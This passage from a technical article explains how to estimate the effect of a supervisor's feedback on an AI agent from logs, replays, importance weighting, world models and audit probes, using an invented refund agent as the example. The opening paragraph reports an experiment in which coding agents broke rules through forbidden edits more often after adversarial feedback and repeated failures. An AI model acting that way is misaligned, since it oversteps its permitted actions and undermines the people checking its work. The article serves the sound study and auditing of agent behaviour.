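Sawarni and colleagues randomize live runs, which avoids restoration but prevents them from comparing two continuations of the same run. In their experiment with coding agents, adversarial feedback after the first failed attempt made the agent 3.3 percentage points more likely to eventually break the rules than a neutral note did (95% interval 0.6 to 6.1). After the fifth failed attempt, the increase was 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9).

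Unlike the model switches in *The Replay Gap*, this experiment changed the feedback. However, the adversarial message encouraged forbidden edits, so the agent may have been following a suggestion rather than responding to criticism. It is also unclear whether the effect grows with each failure. The two intervals overlap, and the second figure includes only runs that had failed five times, so those tasks were probably harder or impossible to solve honestly. To compare the same tasks, a tester could take only the runs that failed at least five times and fork each one after its first and fifth failures.

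## Estimating the effect from logs alone

Sometimes a session can't be rerun because the customers were real, the shop has paid out the money, and no one saved a copy of the order system. A tester who has many recorded sessions and can still query the model can estimate how those sessions would have gone if the agent had ignored the supervisor's comments. The estimate gives more weight to sessions in which the agent acted as it would have without the comments. This method works well over a few decisions but poorly over fifteen. Leaving out the weights is worse, as *The Replay Gap* showed when its predictions from unweighted logs failed.

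### Replaying a log of random choices

News websites had this problem before language-model agents did. A site that wants to test a new rule for choosing its lead story has logs of whether visitors clicked on the story they saw, but not of whether they would have clicked on a different one. Li, Chu and colleagues (2011), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, solved it for algorithms that learn from clicks as they go. Their method needs a log in which the site picked every story at random:

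1. Start the algorithm with an empty history.
2. Take the next logged visit and find out which story the algorithm would show, given its history so far.
3. If the site showed the same story, add the visit and its result to the algorithm's history.
4. Otherwise, discard the visit and leave the history unchanged.
5. At the end, divide the clicks by the number of visits kept.

When each logged story was picked at random from *K* stories, the algorithm's choice matches the logged one with probability 1/*K*, regardless of who the visitor is or whether they clicked. The matching visits are therefore a fair sample of all visits. Li and colleagues prove that every possible history is exactly as likely in the replay as on the live site. This result depends on the logged choices being random. If editors had shown sports stories mostly to sports fans, an algorithm that always chose sports would keep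 mostly fans' visits, and its click rate would look too high.

A test of the method on Yahoo's front page used about 40 million visits, with around 20 stories available at any moment. The estimated click rates were very close to those on live traffic, even though the method discards about 95% of such a log.

The refund agent could take the algorithm's place. Suppose the shop had once picked one of the three replies at random for each request, and the supervisor had commented on every reply. The tester could go through that log twice, showing the agent the real comments the first time and neutral acknowledgements the second. A session of twenty requests would use up about sixty logged requests. Each comment would have to depend only on the current request and reply, which rules out "You paid without a receipt again." The larger obstacle is getting such a log, since no shop wants to pay $900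 refunds at random.

Even an estimate that is right on average can be far off in a single run. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that picks one of two options at random, with equal probability, and then never changes its choice. One option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The true average reward is 0.5, but the estimate from any single run is either 0 or 1, however long the run lasts. The same problem arises with an agent whose first few replies shape the rest of a session, so the tester needs many replayed sessions.

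Most logs contain choices that were partly random but not equally likely. The software can correct for this by keeping each event with probability *c*π/*p*, where *p* is the logged probability of the action, π is its probability under the policy being tested, and *c* is small enough that the result never exceeds 1. A single rare action can force *c* so low that almost no events are kept. In *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2012) let *c* rise until the result exceeds 1 for a small share of events, which introduces some bias but keeps many more events. They also use the discarded events to estimate the average reward.

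In a later test, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) estimated the error rate of a program that learned to classify news articles over 300 rounds. The strict method assembled only one complete history from about 32,000 logged examples, and its estimate was typically off by 0.018. Letting about 1% of events break the limit halved that error to 0.009, but letting 10% break it added enough bias to raise the error to 0.095.

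All these methods discard some events and move on to the next, which is valid only if the next event doesn't depend on earlier ones. Separate customers nearly meet this condition, but a coding session doesn't, because the next error message depends on the last edit. The tester then has to use whole sessions, and very few will contain the required sequence of actions. With three equally likely actions at each of twenty steps, a given sequence appears in about one session in 3.5 billion.

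### Deriving the weights

An agent often acts the same way with and without feedback, so its logs are more useful than logs of random actions. The *feedback-blind policy* is the same agent choosing each action from its history with the feedback removed, here by replacing the supervisor's comments with neutral acknowledgements.

Let *h*ₜ be everything the agent read before its action at step *t*, and let *h*⁻ₜ be the same text with the feedback neutralized. The probability of a recorded session is a product over its steps:

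P(session) = ∏ₜ π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) · *e*(*o*ₜ, *f*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The factor *e* is the probability of the customer's response and the supervisor's comment. Under the feedback-blind policy, π(*a*ₜ | *h*⁻ₜ) replaces π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ), and *e* stays the same. Dividing one product by the other cancels every *e*, which leaves the weight

*W* = ∏ₜ π(*a*ₜ | *h*⁻ₜ) / π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

The tester therefore never has to know how customers behave. For *n* sessions with outcomes *Y*ᵢ, the estimated average outcome under the feedback-blind policy is

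(1/*n*) Σᵢ *W*ᵢ *Y*ᵢ

Subtracting this from the plain average of the outcomes gives the effect of the feedback. The method is called *importance sampling*. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Precup, Sutton and Singh first proposed it for this kind of problem in 2000. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) write the same product for two different agents in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*.

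Suppose a tester has 1,000 recorded sessions with one decision each. The agent asked for a receipt in 800 of them and paid immediately in the other 200. Each group contained 40 fraudulent refunds, so the fraud rate was 5% after a request for a receipt and 20% otherwise. With neutral acknowledgements, the agent would have asked half the time. A session in which it asked gets a weight of 0.50/0.80 = 0.625, and one in which it paid immediately gets 0.50/0.20 = 2.5. The weighted number of frauds is

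40 × 0.625 + 40 × 2.5 = 125

The estimated fraud rate without the comments is 12.5%, compared with 8% in the log, so the comments prevented fraud in about 4.5% of refunds. A one-step replay would have shown the change from 80% to 50% but not its consequences.

Because the product includes all the agent's earlier replies, the method estimates the total effect of the feedback. It assumes that the supervisor keeps commenting but the agent reads neutral text instead of the comments. If the supervisor also sometimes blocks a payment, the estimate includes the blocked payments both when the agent reads the comments and when it reads neutral text.

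### What the weights assume

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that offer help without waiting for a request, lists several conditions for this kind of estimate, including complete records of actions, probabilities and outcomes.

The tester needs the probability with which the agent chose each action, at the original temperature and with the original model. Probabilities saved during the session supply only the denominator of each ratio, so if the provider has withdrawn the model, the tester can't calculate the numerator. Small errors also multiply across actions. If the true probability of paying immediately was 0.20 but the tester uses 0.15, the ratio rises from 2.5 to 3.33, and after five such payments the weight is 4.2 times too large.

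These probabilities are hard to obtain for models that reason before acting, and treating the reasoning as part of the action doesn't help much. Reasoning that mentions a complaint would be extremely unlikely if the agent had never read one, so sessions containing it would get weights close to zero.

Weighting requires overlap, which means that any action the feedback-blind agent might take must also have had some chance of appearing in the log. An agent that always takes its most probable action breaks this condition, and weighting can't recover the results of actions it never took. A strong response to feedback causes the same problem, so the method works worst for agents that adapt strongly. For example, if the agent never pays without a receipt after several complaints, its logs don't show what would happen if it did.

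**The environment must respond only to recorded actions.** Given the same history and action, customers must respond in the same way whichever policy chose the action. A complete log meets this condition because nothing outside it except chance influenced the agent's choice. An incomplete log may not meet it if, for example, the agent also wrote to the customer through a tool that kept no records, because the weight would then leave out an action that may have affected the outcome.

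### How quickly the data run out

A few sessions with very large weights can dominate the estimate. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted sessions that would be as informative:

ESS = (Σᵢ *W*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ *W*ᵢ²

The weights average 1 in the long run, so *n* sessions are worth about *n* divided by the mean square of the weights. For one decision with rates of 0.80 and 0.50, that mean square is

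0.80 × 0.625² + 0.20 × 2.5² = 1.5625

If a session has several independent decisions with these rates, the mean squares multiply.

| Decisions in each session | Mean square of the weights | What 1,000 sessions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5625 | 640 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 410 |
| 5 | 9.31 | 107 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 12 |
| 15 | 808 | 1.2 |

The loss is so fast because typical sessions under the two policies soon differ. Over fifteen decisions, the feedback-blind agent would ask for a receipt eight times or fewer in about 70% of sessions, but only about 18 of the 1,000 logged sessions would have so few requests.

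An effective sample size calculated from the recorded weights may understate the problem. The figure of 1.2 takes into account possible sessions in which the agent asks for a receipt only about three times in fifteen. A session with exactly three requests occurs about once in a million, so a log of 1,000 sessions almost certainly contains none, and its recorded weights would usually give an effective sample size above 10. The average weight is another check. If it is well below 1, the log is probably missing sessions that matter, though an average near 1 doesn't prove that the log is adequate.

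The formula also does not depend on the outcomes. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, lists weak correlation between the weights and the measured quantity as one condition for using the formula. In the fraud example the two are correlated, because fraud is most common in the sessions with a weight of 2.5. The weighted outcome has a variance of 0.25 per session, while live sessions with the feedback-blind agent would have a variance of 0.11. The 1,000 sessions are therefore equivalent to about 440 live ones, rather than the 640 the formula gives.

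There is no standard minimum for the effective sample size. *DARE* (2026) describes a training method that uses reweighted answers to estimate how hard a mathematics problem is for a model. With eight answers per problem, it uses the estimate only if the effective sample size is at least 3, and otherwise uses a cruder prediction. The average error was 0.189 with this threshold and 0.219 with a threshold of 1. Raising the threshold to 5 increased the error to 0.250, because the cruder prediction then replaced more than half of the estimates.

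### Dropping ratios and adding predictions

A refund paid at request 3 can't depend on what the agent writes at request 9. If each request has its own outcome *r*ₜ, the tester can weight it by the ratios up to that request only:

estimate for one session = Σₜ *W*₁:ₜ *r*ₜ

Here *W*₁:ₜ is the product of the first *t* ratios. This is *per-decision importance sampling*. *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) contains a short proof that dropping the later ratios causes no bias. For any history, the average of a ratio over the agent's possible actions is

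Σₐ π(*a* | *h*) · π(*a* | *h*⁻) / π(*a* | *h*) = Σₐ π(*a* | *h*⁻) = 1

Ratios from requests after an outcome therefore add noise to its estimate without changing the average. Dropping them reduces the noise for early outcomes, but estimating an outcome at request 15 still requires all fifteen ratios.

It helps more to estimate only the direct effect at request 15. The tester keeps the first fourteen replies as recorded and uses only the fifteenth ratio. With rates of 0.80 and 0.50, 1,000 sessions give an effective sample size of about 640, regardless of session length. The result estimates what would have happened if the agent had ignored the comments once, at request 15, and read them as usual afterwards.

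Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *n* also reduces the noise, but it introduces a bias that disappears as the log grows (Jiang and Li, 2015, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*). Jiang and Li call the per-decision form of this estimator the most practical of the importance sampling estimators.

A tester can also fit a model that predicts the outcome of each action, but its predictions can be badly biased when used alone. Dudík and colleagues used only such predictions on a real log to estimate the average reward of the policy that had produced it, and their estimate was 21% too high. The estimate from importance weighting was within 1% of the true value.

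A *doubly robust* estimator starts from the prediction and uses the weights to correct it. For a session with one decision, the estimate is

Σₐ π(*a* | *h*⁻) *q̂*(*h*, *a*) + ρ [*Y* − *q̂*(*h*, *a*₁)]

where *q̂* is the predicted outcome, *a*₁ is the logged action and ρ is its ratio. The first term is the predicted outcome under the feedback-blind policy, and the second is the weighted prediction error. The estimate is right on average if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. Meng and colleagues corrected their predictions in the same way when they replayed only some decisions, with the probability of a replay in place of the probability of an action.

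Jiang and Li extended the estimator to sequences by working backwards from the last step:

*D*ₜ = *v̂*(*h*ₜ) + ρₜ [*r*ₜ + *D*ₜ₊₁ − *q̂*(*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]

Now *q̂* predicts the sum of the remaining outcomes after an action, and *v̂* is the average of those predictions under the feedback-blind policy. *D*₁ is the estimate for the session, and *D* is zero after the last step. The tester should fit the predictions on sessions not used for the estimate, because using the same sessions for both can bias the result.

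The predictions remove only the noise from the agent's choice of action. Jiang and Li point out that the variance can stay large even with perfect predictions if the outcomes themselves are random. In the fraud example, perfect predictions lower the variance per session only from 0.25 to 0.21, because nobody can predict which customers will commit fraud.

### Free text and coded actions

So far, each decision has been a choice between asking and paying. A real agent writes a reply, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If removing the comments makes each token of a 200-token reply 3% less likely, the ratio for that reply is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.002.

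Feedback can have a much larger effect than that on a short text. In Gumaan's tests, the error message added 2.84 nats to a tool call's log-probability, making the call about 17 times as likely. For pairs of different agents, Liu and colleagues measured total log-ratios of up to 18 to 35 nats per session, so the weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. *The Replay Gap* adds that a language model can write an unlimited number of texts, and that one policy gives almost no probability to most of what another would write.

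*Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) explains that some training methods avoid the problem by weighting each token separately. This keeps training updates stable, but it doesn't estimate how a session would have ended under the feedback-blind policy, because changing one reply alters everything that follows.

Coding replies into a few types solves most of the problem. The ratio then compares the two probabilities of asking for a receipt in any wording, so the weights return to 0.625 and 2.5. The tester has to estimate these probabilities by sampling many replies at each decision, unless a single token determines the type.

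Coding replies by type assumes that only the type affects the outcome. Suppose the agent asks curtly after complaints and politely after neutral acknowledgements, and customers are more likely to send receipts when asked politely. The log contains mostly curt requests, and weighting by type treats them as polite, so the estimate would understate how well the feedback-blind agent does.

Finer types reduce this bias but also reduce the overlap. In this invented example, the agent still asks for a receipt at rates of 0.80 and 0.50:

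| Type of reply | With real comments | With neutral acknowledgements | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks curtly | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Asks politely | 0.08 | 0.45 | 5.6 |
| Pays immediately | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

The mean square of the weights rises from 1.56 to 3.78. Over five decisions, this reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 sessions from 107 to about 1.3. The tester should choose the types before looking at the outcomes and report whether a slightly finer coding changes the estimate.

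### Sessions that happened to receive different feedback

Importance weighting relies on randomness in the agent's actions, and the log shows how likely each action was. Comparing recorded sessions that contained complaints with sessions that didn't relies instead on differences in the feedback, but complaints don't arrive at random, and the log usually doesn't show how likely each one was.

Suppose half of the sessions involve small refunds and half large ones. The agent tends to pay small refunds without a receipt, so 80% of those sessions contain complaints, compared with 20% of the large-refund sessions.

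| Sessions | Asks for a receipt after complaints | Asks without complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Small refunds | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Large refunds | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| All sessions | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Complaints raise the rate by 5 points for small refunds and by 30 points for large ones, yet across all sessions they seem to lower it by 2 points, because most sessions with complaints involve small refunds, for which the agent rarely asks. Comparing sessions with and without complaints separately for each refund size would correct the estimate in this example. In a real log, complaints also depend on the agent's earlier replies, the details of each request and the supervisor's mood, and the tester can't adjust for anything that the log leaves out.

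Randomizing the feedback prevents this problem. At the start of each live session, the software could flip a coin to choose whether the agent sees the supervisor's comments or neutral acknowledgements. Both groups would then have the same mix of customers on average, so the difference between their average outcomes would estimate the total effect of the comments. This method works with any commercial model because it doesn't require token probabilities or replay.

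The software could instead flip a coin for each comment. This suits a test of one comment's effect, as in the experiments by Sawarni and colleagues, but it is a poor way to measure the effect of all the comments together, because only one session in 16,384 would show neutral text in all fourteen places.

A drawback of randomization is that half of the sessions go without correction. Both groups should still get any facts that the comments contain, as in a replay.

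### Rare sequences in an adapting agent's logs

When the agent that produced the log adapts to its history, checking that every action appears often in the log is not enough to show that the effect can be estimated reliably. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proves this using a small hypothetical environment.

An agent moves along one of two corridors that look identical. At each step it can continue in its corridor or pass through a gate that sends it to the upper or the lower one. The corridors differ only in the final reward, which is 1 with probability 1/4 in one and 3/4 in the other. The evaluator knows everything except which corridor the agent enters if its first action is to continue. The policy under test always continues, so its average reward depends on which corridor that is.

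The agent that produced the log often passes through gates. After the first gate, its position no longer depends on where it started, so the session reveals nothing about the missing fact. The agent picks each action with probability 1/3 at first. As long as it hasn't used a gate, it then continues with probability 2/3. For *H* steps, the share of informative sessions is

(1/3) × (2/3)^(*H*−2)

At 24 steps, this is about one session in 22,000, even though the agent gives every action a probability of at least 1/6 at every step and spends plenty of time in both corridors.

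| Steps | Logged sessions needed for a 90% chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| 4 | 43 |
| 12 | 1,110 |
| 24 | 143,982 |

These figures are for the best possible estimator, so better weights or predictions can't lower them. Seven fresh sessions from the policy under test are enough, however long the sessions are.

A refund session could have a similar structure. Suppose the shop's payment provider freezes an account after fifteen payments in a row without a receipt. A feedback-blind agent might make all fifteen, but the recorded agent nearly always received a complaint and asked for a receipt first, so the log could contain thousands of unverified payments without showing a freeze.

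The proof concerns a worst case, which Jajoo doesn't present as typical. If the agent could see its corridor after the first step, four logged sessions would be enough. Logs are therefore more useful when an action's consequences appear soon, before later actions hide them.

### Simulators learned from logs

The tester can also train a simulator, or *world model*, on the log to predict what the environment would return after each action. They can then run the agent in the simulator with and without the feedback, even if the agent takes sequences of actions that never appear in the log.

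Liu and colleagues built such a simulator for language-model agents. It represents each web page or message as a list of numbers and generates the next one by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The agent reads the result and chooses an action, and the simulator generates the response. A separate component predicts the rewards.

They tested it on question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. In most comparisons, they made five versions of an agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They compared the simulator's ranking of the versions with the ranking from real runs. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.82 over six comparisons and was positive in all of them. The average was −0.61 for importance sampling and 0.48 for importance sampling with normalized weights.

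Five versions is a very small sample, and in one comparison the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Random actions also tend to make an agent much worse, so the versions were probably easier to rank than an agent with and without a supervisor's comments would be. A feedback test has to estimate the size of the difference as well as its direction, but Liu and colleagues note that rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted values are accurate.

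The simulator must also correctly predict what happens after actions that are rare in the log, since the feedback-blind agent would take them more often. If the logged agent rarely paid large refunds immediately, the simulator has few examples of what happens next. Running the feedback-blind agent in both the simulator and a few live sessions would show whether the predictions hold for such actions.

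### Adding a few targeted trials

If the operator allows a small number of live trials, the tester can use them to fill the gaps in the log. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, developed a method for choosing these trials, which they call probes. They measure the mismatch between the data and the policy under test by

Ψ = Σ *d*(*s*, *a*)² / *q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *d* is how often the policy under test would take action *a* in state *s*, and *q* is how often that combination appears in the logs and probes together. Ψ is the mean square of the weights *d*/*q*. It is 1 when *d* and *q* match and grows when the data lack something the policy often does. For one decision with rates of 0.80 and 0.50, it again equals 1.5625.

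If the tester adds 100 probes to the 1,000 one-decision sessions and the agent pays immediately in every probe, immediate payments make up 300 of the 1,100 records and Ψ falls to 1.26. The effective sample size rises from 640 to about 873. Another 100 ordinary sessions would have raised it only to 704.

In longer sessions, testers can't freely choose the state where a probe starts, because the agent has to reach it through its own actions. Li, Bi and Ding therefore search only for patterns of state visits that the environment allows. They run the probes in several rounds, using the results of each to plan the next. This gave more accurate estimates than logs alone in their tests on a grid world, a simulated moon landing and recorded driving data.

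The method assumes a short list of actions and a state that contains everything that affects what happens next. For a language-model agent, that state is the whole transcript, and almost every transcript occurs only once. The tester would have to reduce it to a few facts, such as the size of the refund and the number of complaints so far, and anything left out could bias the estimate. The tester also needs to know how the policy under test would act in each of these states. For the refund agent, this means sampling its replies with neutral acknowledgements.
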